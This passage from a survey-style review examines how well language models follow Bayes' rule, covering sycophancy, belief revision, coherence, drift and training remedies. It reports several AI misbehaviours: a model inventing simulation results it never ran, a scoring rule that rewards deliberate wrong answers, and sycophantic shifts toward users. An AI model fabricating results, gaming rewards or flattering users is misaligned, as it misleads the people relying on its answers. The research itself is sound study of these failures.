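The comparison assumes that the user's opinion is no better evidence than the stranger's. If the question were about the user's own life, the user would know more, and a larger shift would be correct. Here the user had no evident advantage, since the models were reading prepared dialogues and stories. The comparison could also understate sycophancy. As Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, a prompt that cites only one person's view may hint that the user shares it, and the results for the stranger's opinion would then already include some sycophancy.

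The study also tested whether sycophancy moves a model further from the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Averaged over all questions, the effect was small and inconsistent. The typical error of the direct estimates rose by up to 6 points in four models and fell by 1 to 3 points in the other two. Following the user increased the error when a model had already overshot the implied posterior, and usually reduced it when the model had undershot.

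That pattern is nearly true by definition. If a model's figures imply 60 per cent, raising an estimate of 70 always increases the error, while raising an estimate of 50 reduces it unless the new estimate goes past 70. A smaller error therefore does not prove better reasoning. If a user's optimistic guess moves the model's estimate from 50 to 58, the estimate has improved by luck, and a pessimistic guess would have moved it to 42.

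### Withdrawing a conclusion

Evidence can also remove the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on this with Belief-R, a set of questions adapted from a 1989 psychology experiment by Ruth Byrne. In its standard example, a student studies late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one, so the model should conclude that she will study late. The model then reads one more premise. One version adds that she will study late if the library stays open, and the expected answer becomes that she may or may not. Another adds that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, and the conclusion should stand because textbooks are only another reason to go.

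Belief-R contains 1,074 questions that call for withdrawing a conclusion and 670 that call for keeping it. Both kinds are necessary because a model that always answered "may or may not" would, without any judgement, be right on every withdrawal question and on 62 per cent of the whole set. Wilie and colleagues found that the models generally struggled, and that those better at withdrawing conclusions were often worse at keeping them. More elaborate prompts did not help much.

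Some of these failures may be logically correct answers. The question asks what must follow if all the premises are true. Under the first premise, having an essay is enough to send the student to the library, and no later premise cancels that, so the original conclusion still follows by strict deduction. The expected answer relies on the everyday inference that a closed library would stop her. In terms of probability, the new premise matters only because it raises doubt about whether the library is open. A model that keeps its conclusion may therefore be reasoning strictly rather than failing to revise, and scoring against answers set by human majority vote does not distinguish the two.

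*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by editing the premises so that logic alone determines the new answer. Each edit adds support for a conclusion, removes that support, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, or adds something irrelevant. The model answers "true", "false" or "uncertain" before and after the edit.

| Model | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit | Kept an outdated answer |
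|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% |

The last column covers cases where the model's first answer was right and the edit should have changed it. Qwen3-1.7B got every case right when the edit added support, but none when it removed support or defeated the conclusion. The fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" after every edit. That answer was correct whenever the support was gone, so getting those cases right didn't show that it could revise. Phi-4-mini did much better but changed its answer after some irrelevant edits.

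Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 cases, so one case changes a model's score by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the models are very small by current standards. They also had to pick a label immediately, without the written reasoning that had corrected most of the errors with coin counts. The study shows that a model's ability to solve a problem can differ from its ability to revise the solution, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the models people now use.

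The failure to withdraw an answer looks like the reverse of Gemma's collapse under contradictory advice. This could be because an adviser gives the model the opposite answer, while a deleted premise requires the model to infer that its answer is no longer supported. Choice-supportive bias may also contribute, because the second question in *DeltaLogic* comes later in the same dialogue as the first. Hiding the model's first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would show how much of the inertia comes from having already answered and how much from failing to infer what the edit implies.

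## Whether models' own probabilities fit Bayes' rule

A coherence test checks whether four of a model's probabilities fit Bayes' rule: its prior for a claim, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and its posterior. Atwell and colleagues used this kind of test in their study of sycophancy. Researchers usually don't give the model any odds, and they don't need a correct answer to compare with the model's, as they did in the urn game and Dhanda's logic problems.

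Suppose a model gives a claim a 30 per cent chance. It also says that a piece of evidence would appear 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. The prior odds are 3 to 7 and the likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds should be:

3/7 × 2 = 6/7, which is a probability of 46 per cent

If the model reports 70 per cent, at least one of its four numbers must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. A posterior of 70 per cent would fit Bayes' rule if the prior had been 54 per cent, or if the likelihood ratio had been 5.4.

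### Coherence and model size

Imran and colleagues tested whether larger models are more coherent, using continuation probabilities. One set of their prompts concerns novelists. They measured how probable a model finds "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the name of a speaker's favourite author, both before and after the speaker mentions a liking for social observers. They also measured how probable the model finds that remark once the speaker has named each author. These probabilities give two quantities for each pair of authors:

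expected update = log (likelihood ratio of the remark)

observed update = log (posterior odds ÷ prior odds)

The two are equal if the model follows Bayes' rule. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 cases in ten categories. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear relation.

The researchers tested five families of base models, which are trained only to predict text. The table compares a small and a large model from each family, and its last two columns describe the larger one.

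| Family (billions of parameters) | Coefficient, smaller model | Coefficient, larger model | Updates in the expected direction | Slope of observed on expected updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.14 and 1.6) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 68% | 0.33 |
| Pythia (0.21 and 12) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 74% | 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 (1.7 and 10) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 74% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 (1.2 and 8) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3.1 and 15) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 76% | 0.48 |

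Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability. Longer training of the same model seemed to raise it too, but that trend was not statistically significant.

These models were still far from following Bayes' rule. Even the best one updated in the wrong direction, judged by its own likelihoods, in about a quarter of cases. Every slope was also well below 1, so the models updated too little on average. The larger Llama model's slope was 0.46, which means that evidence that should double the odds would multiply them by only 2^0.46, or about 1.4. A prior of 30 per cent would then rise to 37 per cent instead of 46. The coefficient does not measure this shortfall, because a model that made every update half the correct size on the logarithmic scale would still score a perfect 1.

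Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The slopes were lower where the model assigned the remarks lower probabilities, and it assigned much lower probabilities to the remarks than to the authors' names. The probability of a whole remark depends on its wording as well as its meaning. This adds noise to the expected update, which flattens the slope. Imran and colleagues do not determine the cause.

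They also had to explain why an earlier comparison by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. They suggest that the earlier study measured the size of errors, which gives confident models worse scores. For example, a less confident model that should move by 0.2 but moves by 0.1 has an error of 0.1. A more confident model that should move by 2 but moves by 1 has an error ten times as large, although both made half the correct update.

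### A test of absolute fit

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about models that answer without reasoning first. They tested five open models trained to follow instructions, including Microsoft's Phi-4, Qwen-2.5-32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on two tasks that require many updates in a row.

One was Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. After each answer, the researchers asked the model how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, and rescaled these scores to total 100 per cent. They also asked how probable each answer was for each animal, taking each question separately. Because all candidates start out equally likely, multiplying these probabilities for each animal gives the posterior implied by the model's own likelihoods.

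Small misjudgements matter more in a long game. Suppose a model gives each of ten answers a 90 per cent probability if the animal is an otter and 80 per cent if it is a beaver. Together, the answers favour the otter by (0.9 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a 76 per cent chance. A model that instead scored the otter's overall fit at 90 and the beaver's at 80 would give the otter only 53 per cent.

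In the other task, which concerned invented proteins, the prompt stated a prior for each protein and the distribution of every measurement, so the correct posterior did not depend on the model's own judgement. In one case with four equally likely proteins, a measurement was about 29 times as probable for a protein named Xylocorein as for one named Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The correct probability for Xylocorein was therefore 96.7 per cent. Gemma 4 31B gave that answer with reasoning, but without reasoning it gave 64.3 per cent, as if the measurement had been only 1.8 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase.

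Filbry and colleagues compared the models with a program that updated by Bayes' rule and chose its own questions or experiments. In both tasks, every model without reasoning ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points below the program's. Some of that gap arises because a model with distorted beliefs also chooses less useful questions.

When models reasoned before answering, the gap nearly closed on proteins for the best model and narrowed considerably in Twenty Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The protein result is better evidence, because some of the improvement in Twenty Questions could come from a change in how beliefs were measured. The researchers used next-word probabilities when reasoning was off and the models' stated numbers when it was on.

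### Probabilities from separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues also checked simpler rules of probability using forecasts of real events. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88 per cent chance that it would not. Anyone who accepted both figures as fair prices would pay $1.23 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out $1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The model also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75 per cent of the Donbas than that it would control at least 70 per cent, which is inconsistent because the first outcome includes the second.

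The test covered three models and 30 groups of related questions. When the models answered each question in a new conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the groups. When they answered related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B had a violation in only one group.

The high rate overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any mismatch, however small, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts, so answers of 50 and 52 to a question and its opposite would count as much as 35 and 88. The low rate may understate the problem, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35 only needs to subtract it from 100. Collecting a prior and a posterior involves the same choice between separate conversations, which add random variation, and a shared one, which lets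 the model make its later answers match its earlier ones.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Imran and colleagues asked whether coherence improves with model size, and Filbry and colleagues asked how close it comes to what Bayes' rule requires. Their answers are compatible, since the larger Llama model was more coherent than the smaller one but its updates still had less than half the correct slope. Ten pieces of evidence that each double the odds should take a model from even odds to 1,024 to 1, but at that slope it would reach only about 24 to 1.

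Filbry and colleagues found that, without reasoning, the newer models often picked the most probable protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

The choice of measure does not fully explain the disagreement. Imran and colleagues used only continuation probabilities and the protein task used only stated numbers, but Twenty Questions without reasoning also used next-word probabilities and still showed large errors. The models also differed. Imran and colleagues tested base models with at most 15 billion parameters and said that their trend might not hold for larger models or those with further training. No one has yet computed the coherence coefficient for Filbry and colleagues' models with and without reasoning, which would show how far the trend continues.

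### Bayesian hypocrisy

Vitali and Banaji compared a model's own calculations with its opinion of a person who seemed to reason in the same way. As well as the hospital puzzle, they gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models estimated how likely each was to be the pilot, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Their updated probabilities were close to those given by applying Bayes' rule to their own figures.

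This test was as easy as the hospital puzzle. In 99 per cent of GPT-4o's sessions and 96 per cent of Claude's, the model answered that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control, so Bayes' rule implied a posterior of 100 per cent. GPT-4o still answered below 95 per cent in about a quarter of its 840 sessions.

Later in the same session, the models read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. The median ratings were 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, compared with 3 to 4 for people in an earlier study. Claude gave a 1 for fairness and justness every time. Vitali and Banaji call the combination Bayesian hypocrisy, a term from that earlier study.

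The charge of hypocrisy is weaker for the models than for people. In the hospital puzzle, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. A low accuracy rating is therefore consistent with the models' own numbers. People tended to say that some nurses perform surgery, which means the base rate can matter and makes their disapproval harder to reconcile with their calculations. The fairness ratings are a separate matter, since someone can consistently think it unfair to judge individuals by their sex even when the judgement is accurate.

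The models' disapproval was also less selective than people's. In the earlier research, people judged Person X less harshly when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker instead of doctor. When Vitali and Banaji asked the models about the same three jobs, both models condemned the statement in every case. When the models had money to give away, Claude typically gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

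### Predictions after reading invented data

Coherence over time requires the martingale property, which means that a rational agent's expected future probability equals its present one. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, by Falck, Wang and Holmes, tests for this property by having a model continue a series of data and then make predictions based on its own output. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's outcome immediately or after generating results for other patients. The generated results add no information, so the model's average prediction over many such generations should equal its immediate prediction.

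Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 coin-like observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, their predictions drifted more often. The researchers note that rare lapses add up. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step has a 22 per cent chance of at least one within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

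The models did worse on other data. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over 50 generated values. When the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* refines the method by reading the probabilities of all possible answers directly instead of estimating them from samples, so that sampling noise cannot be mistaken for a change in belief.

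These results show that some models' predictions can drift without any outside evidence. This is relevant to debates because a debater also reads its own text. But it reads its opponent's speeches too, and the experiments did not test whether the drift favours a side the model has to defend.

### The cost of failing the test

A model can violate Bayes' rule by too little to matter. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail exact tests, and they measure how much the failures reduce predictive accuracy. They focus on the order of independent observations, which should not affect a prediction but does affect models' predictions.

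They score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits. Predicting a fair coin correctly costs one bit per toss. A forecaster who instead gives heads a probability *q* pays an extra cost, on average, of:

−½ × log₂(4q(1 − q))

After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian predictor's when there were two possible outcomes and 0.039 bits higher when there were four. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. To avoid extreme penalties, the researchers gave 1 per cent of the weight in each prediction to an even split across the outcomes before scoring it. With few examples, the models' predictions, averaged over different orderings of the examples, were closer to the Bayesian predictor's than to the raw frequencies, which give no chance to an outcome that has not yet appeared.

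Losses this small do not rule out the kind of error seen in debates. By the formula, giving a probability of 57 per cent when the true one is 50 adds a loss of 0.014 bits, less than the 7-billion-parameter model's extra loss with two outcomes. The measure is useful for judging the total score over many predictions, but it does not show the direction of the errors, which is needed to tell whether confidence drifts upwards.

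"Bayesian in expectation" means Bayesian on average over the different orders in which the same evidence could be presented. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 40 per cent chance of heads after reading the tosses in one order and 60 per cent after reading them in another. The average is the correct 50 per cent, but a user who asks once gets 40 or 60, and either answer has an expected log loss 0.029 bits higher than the correct one. Averaging the model's answers over several orders would help, but only where order carries no information. It would be wrong for a debate, because a rebuttal responds to what came before it.

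How much order worsens predictions also varies a good deal between models and tasks. On factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orders improved Qwen2.5-7B's predictions by about 0.15 bits per token and Llama-3.1-8B's by about 0.014. Chlon and colleagues trace the effect to how models encode position. Small models that they trained without position information gave the same prediction whatever the order. When they restarted Qwen2.5-7B's position numbering at each example, its sensitivity to order fell by a factor of about 21, but it did much worse on a task where the first example was the relevant one.

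### Whether reasoning entrenches the starting view

Falck and colleagues had models continue lists of data. A study by He and colleagues used ordinary written reasoning instead, and tested whether a model's first estimate predicts how that estimate will change. Their Martingale Score is the slope of the change against the first estimate, and it is positive when high first estimates tend to rise relative to low ones.

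The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject academic papers. They ran each model with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to support its initial view. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive.

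| Type of question | Average score per reasoning step | Widening of a 60-point gap in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 2 points |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 0.086 | 5 points |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 6 points |

The last column uses two questions with starting estimates of 20 and 80 per cent. If the slope for forecasts stayed constant over five steps, the gap between the two estimates would grow from 60 points to 72. The prompt to think critically made almost no difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special prompt.

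A model can be right to move away from 50 per cent as it thinks. If its first estimates are too cautious, so that events it puts at 70 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time, it should become more confident. He and colleagues therefore compared the scores with accuracy. In forecasting, combinations of model and prompt with larger scores also had worse Brier scores, so the extra confidence doesn't seem to have been justified. This is a correlation, though, and weaker models might be both more entrenched and less accurate for other reasons. The researchers did not find the same link for academic papers.

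The scores also depend on how a second model rated the confidence expressed in the text. Writers often begin with hedges and end with a conclusion, so a model that favoured one answer throughout could seem to grow more confident because its last paragraph was more definite than its first. Random errors in the first rating would have the opposite effect, since an estimate that was too high by chance would tend to fall at the next rating. The study cannot separate these effects, although human raters broadly agreed with the second model's ratings.

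The evidence suggests that written reasoning often strengthens a model's starting view, but not that longer reasoning has a larger effect. He and colleagues did not compare short and long reasoning on the same questions, and they did not systematically study models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1, which is trained to do so, scored lower than the company's general model, V3, on all three types of question when neither had a special prompt. Reasoning brought the models Filbry and colleagues tested closer to the correct posterior when the prompt supplied every number needed. Reasoning may help when there is something to calculate, but entrench a view when the model can choose which arguments to consider.

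Debate gave weaker signs of entrenchment than solitary reasoning. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, only 15 of the 54 scores were statistically significant, and none of those were in forecasting. This does not conflict with the rise from 50 to 57 per cent in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, which concerned belief about who would win, because He et al. measured belief about the question under debate.

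### Coherent answers that ignore the stated odds

A model's probabilities can fit Bayes' rule even when it ignores the base rate in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that 1 per cent of people have a disease, while the model reports a prior of 30 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 2 and a posterior of 46 per cent. Those numbers are consistent with Bayes' rule, so the model passes the coherence test, but the stated rate would have given a posterior of about 2 per cent. A test of whether a model uses stated odds therefore also has to compare its prior with the number in the prompt.

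A model can also start from the stated odds and make every update correctly, yet give estimates that average well above or below those odds. Suppose a debater starts at 50 per cent and estimates that a certain good sign appears for 60 per cent of winners and 45 per cent of losers. The likelihood ratio is 4/3, so the debater should move to 57 per cent when the sign appears. Half of all debaters win, so the sign should appear in 52.5 per cent of debates, and in the others the debater should drop to 42 per cent. If it finds the sign in every debate, its prior, two likelihoods and posterior will fit Bayes' rule each time, but its final estimates will average 57 per cent instead of 50. The error is in how it reads the speeches, which those four numbers do not record.

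Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a model acts on its probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats coherence and acting on reported beliefs as separate properties. It tests coherence with the law of iterated expectation, the rule behind the martingale property. A model could pass that test and then ignore its probabilities when betting, or fail it and still act on the beliefs it reports.

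## Calculation, tools and training as remedies

Changes to the prompt have had mixed success. Asking debaters how their opponent could win slowed the growth of their confidence but left it far too high, and telling forecasters to start from a base rate helped only slightly, if at all. Writing out the counts of heads and tails worked much better, because the model could then calculate the answer instead of estimating it. Code lets a model do harder calculations, and further training may improve its updating even when nobody asks it to calculate.

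### Letting the model run code

To update a probability, a model has to set up the problem and then compute the answer. Setting it up means deciding which possibilities to consider, how likely each was at the start, and how likely the evidence would be if each were true. Filbry and colleagues tested whether code helps, using a harder version of their task about invented proteins.

In this version, each protein has hidden attributes that influence one another, and each measurement depends on one or more of them. The probability of a result for a given protein is an average over all the sets of attributes it might have, and no simple formula gives that average. A standard way to estimate it is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random sets of attributes, calculates how probable the result is for each set, and takes the mean.

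Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly without tools and chose Monte Carlo simulation because the average had no simple formula. It could not run a simulation, but reported invented results as if it had. The table shows the probabilities it gave, after two measurements, for four proteins that were initially equally likely.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
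|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

When instructed not to simulate, the model simplified the problem by using average attributes and ruled out two proteins that had a combined 42 per cent chance. Wrongly assigning a probability of zero is especially harmful in a long task, because multiplying zero odds by any later likelihood ratio still gives zero.

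With access to Python, the model wrote a working simulation that drew a million samples per protein. Over runs of six experiments, it did about as well as a program that updated by Bayes' rule. Code therefore fixed the model's calculation; its set-up of the problem had already been correct. Filbry and colleagues tested code with only this model. Not all models invented results; Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and approximated the answer instead.

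The set-up was also easier than most real problems, because the prompt supplied every starting probability and distribution. A debater would have to judge for itself how strongly each speech bears on the result, and code would not correct a debater that treated every speech as a sign that it was winning.

Some systems leave much of the updating to an outside program and use the language model mainly for individual judgements. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models did about as well when they handled the whole update themselves, but still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities, partly because models' answers are less consistent between conversations than within one.

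### Training on an ideal assistant's guesses

Code is little help when nobody can write down the probabilities. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach models to update through examples. The model had to infer a simulated user's flight preferences over five rounds. In each round, it recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred.

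Without extra training, Gemma 2 9B chose the right flight 37 per cent of the time after one round of feedback and still 37 per cent after five. Random guessing would give 33 per cent. The best of the eight models tested, Llama 3 70B, reached 58 per cent. People playing the assistant improved from 39 to 47 per cent, and an ideal Bayesian program improved from 58 to 81 per cent. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds meaningfully improved their results.

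van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Reason Like Bayesians*, say that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. That is a sensible base rate for real travellers, but the simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. The models' low scores after one round may therefore partly reflect a reasonable prior applied to an odd population. Their failure to improve is harder to excuse, since a user who keeps choosing expensive flights is giving clear evidence against that prior.

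The training, which Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching, works as follows:

1. The researchers create a simulated user with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There are 624 possible sets of preferences.
2. A program called the Bayesian Assistant treats all 624 sets as equally likely at first. In each round, it recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user under its current probabilities.
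3. The user reveals the preferred flight, and the program uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the sets of preferences that fit this choice.
4. The five-round conversation becomes a training text. The language model learns to predict the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

The researchers generated ten conversations for each set of preferences, or 6,240 in all. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same models on conversations with an assistant that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight.

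Training on guesses that are sometimes wrong can be better than training on correct answers, because the correct answer often depends on information the model does not have. Suppose a user's first choice leaves three equally likely sets of preferences, two of which favour flight 1 in the next round and one of which favours flight 2. The Bayesian Assistant always recommends flight 1, which is the best guess. The assistant that knows the answer recommends flight 2 in a third of these conversations, even though the model sees the same information in all of them. A model could eventually learn from these examples that flight 1 is the better guess, but it would need more of them than it would from the Bayesian Assistant.

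In the flight task, the correct answer often differs from the best available guess. After one round of feedback, the ideal program is right only 58 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They expected the program's guesses to teach a model to remain uncertain while it has little evidence.

They then tested the trained models on hotel recommendations and on shopping for real products, neither of which had appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round.

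| Task and model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
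| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The improvement carried over to both new tasks. Training on the ideal program's guesses beat training on correct answers by an average of 14 points for flights, 11 for hotels and 7 for shopping, so its advantage shrank as the tasks became less like the training. In shopping, Qwen also got most of its gain from training on correct answers, so the gain may owe more to practice at recommending things than to better updating. Models trained directly on shopping did even better. The shopping result is still the most useful of the three, because an ideal Bayesian program for that task would be hard to write.

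Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well from the first round, since real people's preferences are easier to guess, but did not improve with feedback. The trained models did improve, and they beat the Bayesian Assistant, which assumed that users always chose according to fixed preferences, whereas real people's choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences.

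Every model that received this training had at most 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit.

### What the training changed inside the models

A trained model could copy the ideal program's recommendations without forming similar beliefs about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for those beliefs in the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. The title's "beliefs" are mainly those a model has formed from the user's earlier choices, so the title does not mean that the models began with a faulty prior.

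The researchers fitted simple formulas that estimated these beliefs from a model's internal activity. They then gave the estimates to a program that chose flights using the Bayesian Assistant's rule. If a model had good beliefs but used them badly, the program should agree with the Bayesian Assistant more often than the model did.

| Model and training | Model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | Agreement of a program using the model's beliefs |
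|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ideal guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Gemma, correct answers | 69% | 78% |
| Llama, ideal guesses | 83% | 86% |
| Llama, correct answers | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen, ideal guesses | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen, correct answers | 68% | 74% |

The results for Gemma and Llama support the title. After training on ideal guesses, these models used their beliefs almost as well as the program did, so most of their remaining error came from the beliefs themselves. The results for Qwen do not support the title, because Qwen lost about as much from how it used its beliefs after training on ideal guesses as after training on correct answers.

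Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the model's beliefs directly, by blending in activity typical of conversations with users who strongly liked or disliked a feature. They scored how well the model matched the Bayesian Assistant in changing or keeping its recommendation. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50 per cent. Gemma scored 77 per cent after training on ideal guesses and slightly above 50 after training on correct answers. The effect was smaller in Llama and nearly absent in Qwen.

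The training does not seem to have taught Gemma to keep a running total of the evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the routes that carry information between parts of the conversation. When the model could use all the earlier choices together but could not carry conclusions from round to round, its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84 to 68 per cent. When it could use only the latest feedback and the conclusions it had carried forward, agreement fell to 56 per cent. Neither restriction matches how the model works, but the larger fall fits Li and colleagues' proposal that models look back over the text each time they answer.

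### Rewarding accurate confidence

Bayesian teaching trains a model to make good recommendations, but not to state a probability. Reinforcement learning can train a model to state one. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Arnold and colleagues also scored models' trust in a reporter over several rounds, but those scores appeared only in the prompt and did not change the models' parameters.

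Many developers reward models only for correct answers, which encourages them to guess when they are unsure, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, however confidently the model states it.

Researchers can measure misplaced confidence with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that is right nine times in ten therefore averages 0.09 if it always states 90 per cent confidence, and 0.10 if it always states either 80 or 100 per cent.

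*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds this penalty to the usual reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is:

c − (q − c)²

A model with a probability *p* of being right gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*, and that reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This reward rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

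A logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence also favours honest confidence, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it can reward deliberate mistakes. With natural logarithms, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. It could score zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

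In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, training on correctness alone made calibration worse, while training with the combined reward improved it. Weighting answers by the models' stated confidence when combining several answers to the same question also improved accuracy. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) instead rewards only the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given, so that the training does not disturb its accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

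All three methods compare confidence with whether the answer turned out to be right, which depends partly on luck. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used problems with a known correct probability, so they could penalise the squared distance between the model's estimate and that probability. This training target has the same advantage as the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, because it depends only on the evidence in the prompt.

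Qwen3-8B was trained separately on weather descriptions, clinical notes and tables of past cases. The model had to give a probability and make a decision with stated penalties for errors. For example, if the penalty is 7 for a false hail warning and 3 for a missed storm, a forecaster should issue a warning only when the chance of hail is above 70 per cent.

Training that rewarded accurate probabilities improved the model's probabilities in all three tasks, but its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but only slightly improved the probabilities. Splitting the training between the two rewards improved both. Decisions also improved when the model stated its probability first and could still see it when choosing, so a user who wants a decision should probably ask for the probability first in the same conversation.

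Telling a model the correct probability may not improve its decisions unless it can also reason about what that probability implies. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and the costs, so it only had to choose an action. With a medium amount of reasoning, it reliably chose the best one. Without reasoning, it did so only 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

The gains from training carried over to costs the model had not seen and to decisions with a third option, to defer. Sun and colleagues did not test whether training on weather, for instance, improves clinical estimates. Qiu and colleagues' shopping result is therefore stronger evidence about transfer between subjects, although it measures recommendations instead of stated probabilities.

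### Stated odds in a long contest

None of these studies told a model its chance of winning and then followed its confidence through a long contest. Filbry and colleagues stated the starting probabilities in their protein task, but the task had only six experiments and no opponent. The flight task had no opponent in training or testing, and its ideal program started from equal probabilities. Sun and colleagues asked for a single estimate from a fixed set of evidence, and the other reinforcement learning methods concern a model's confidence in its own answers.

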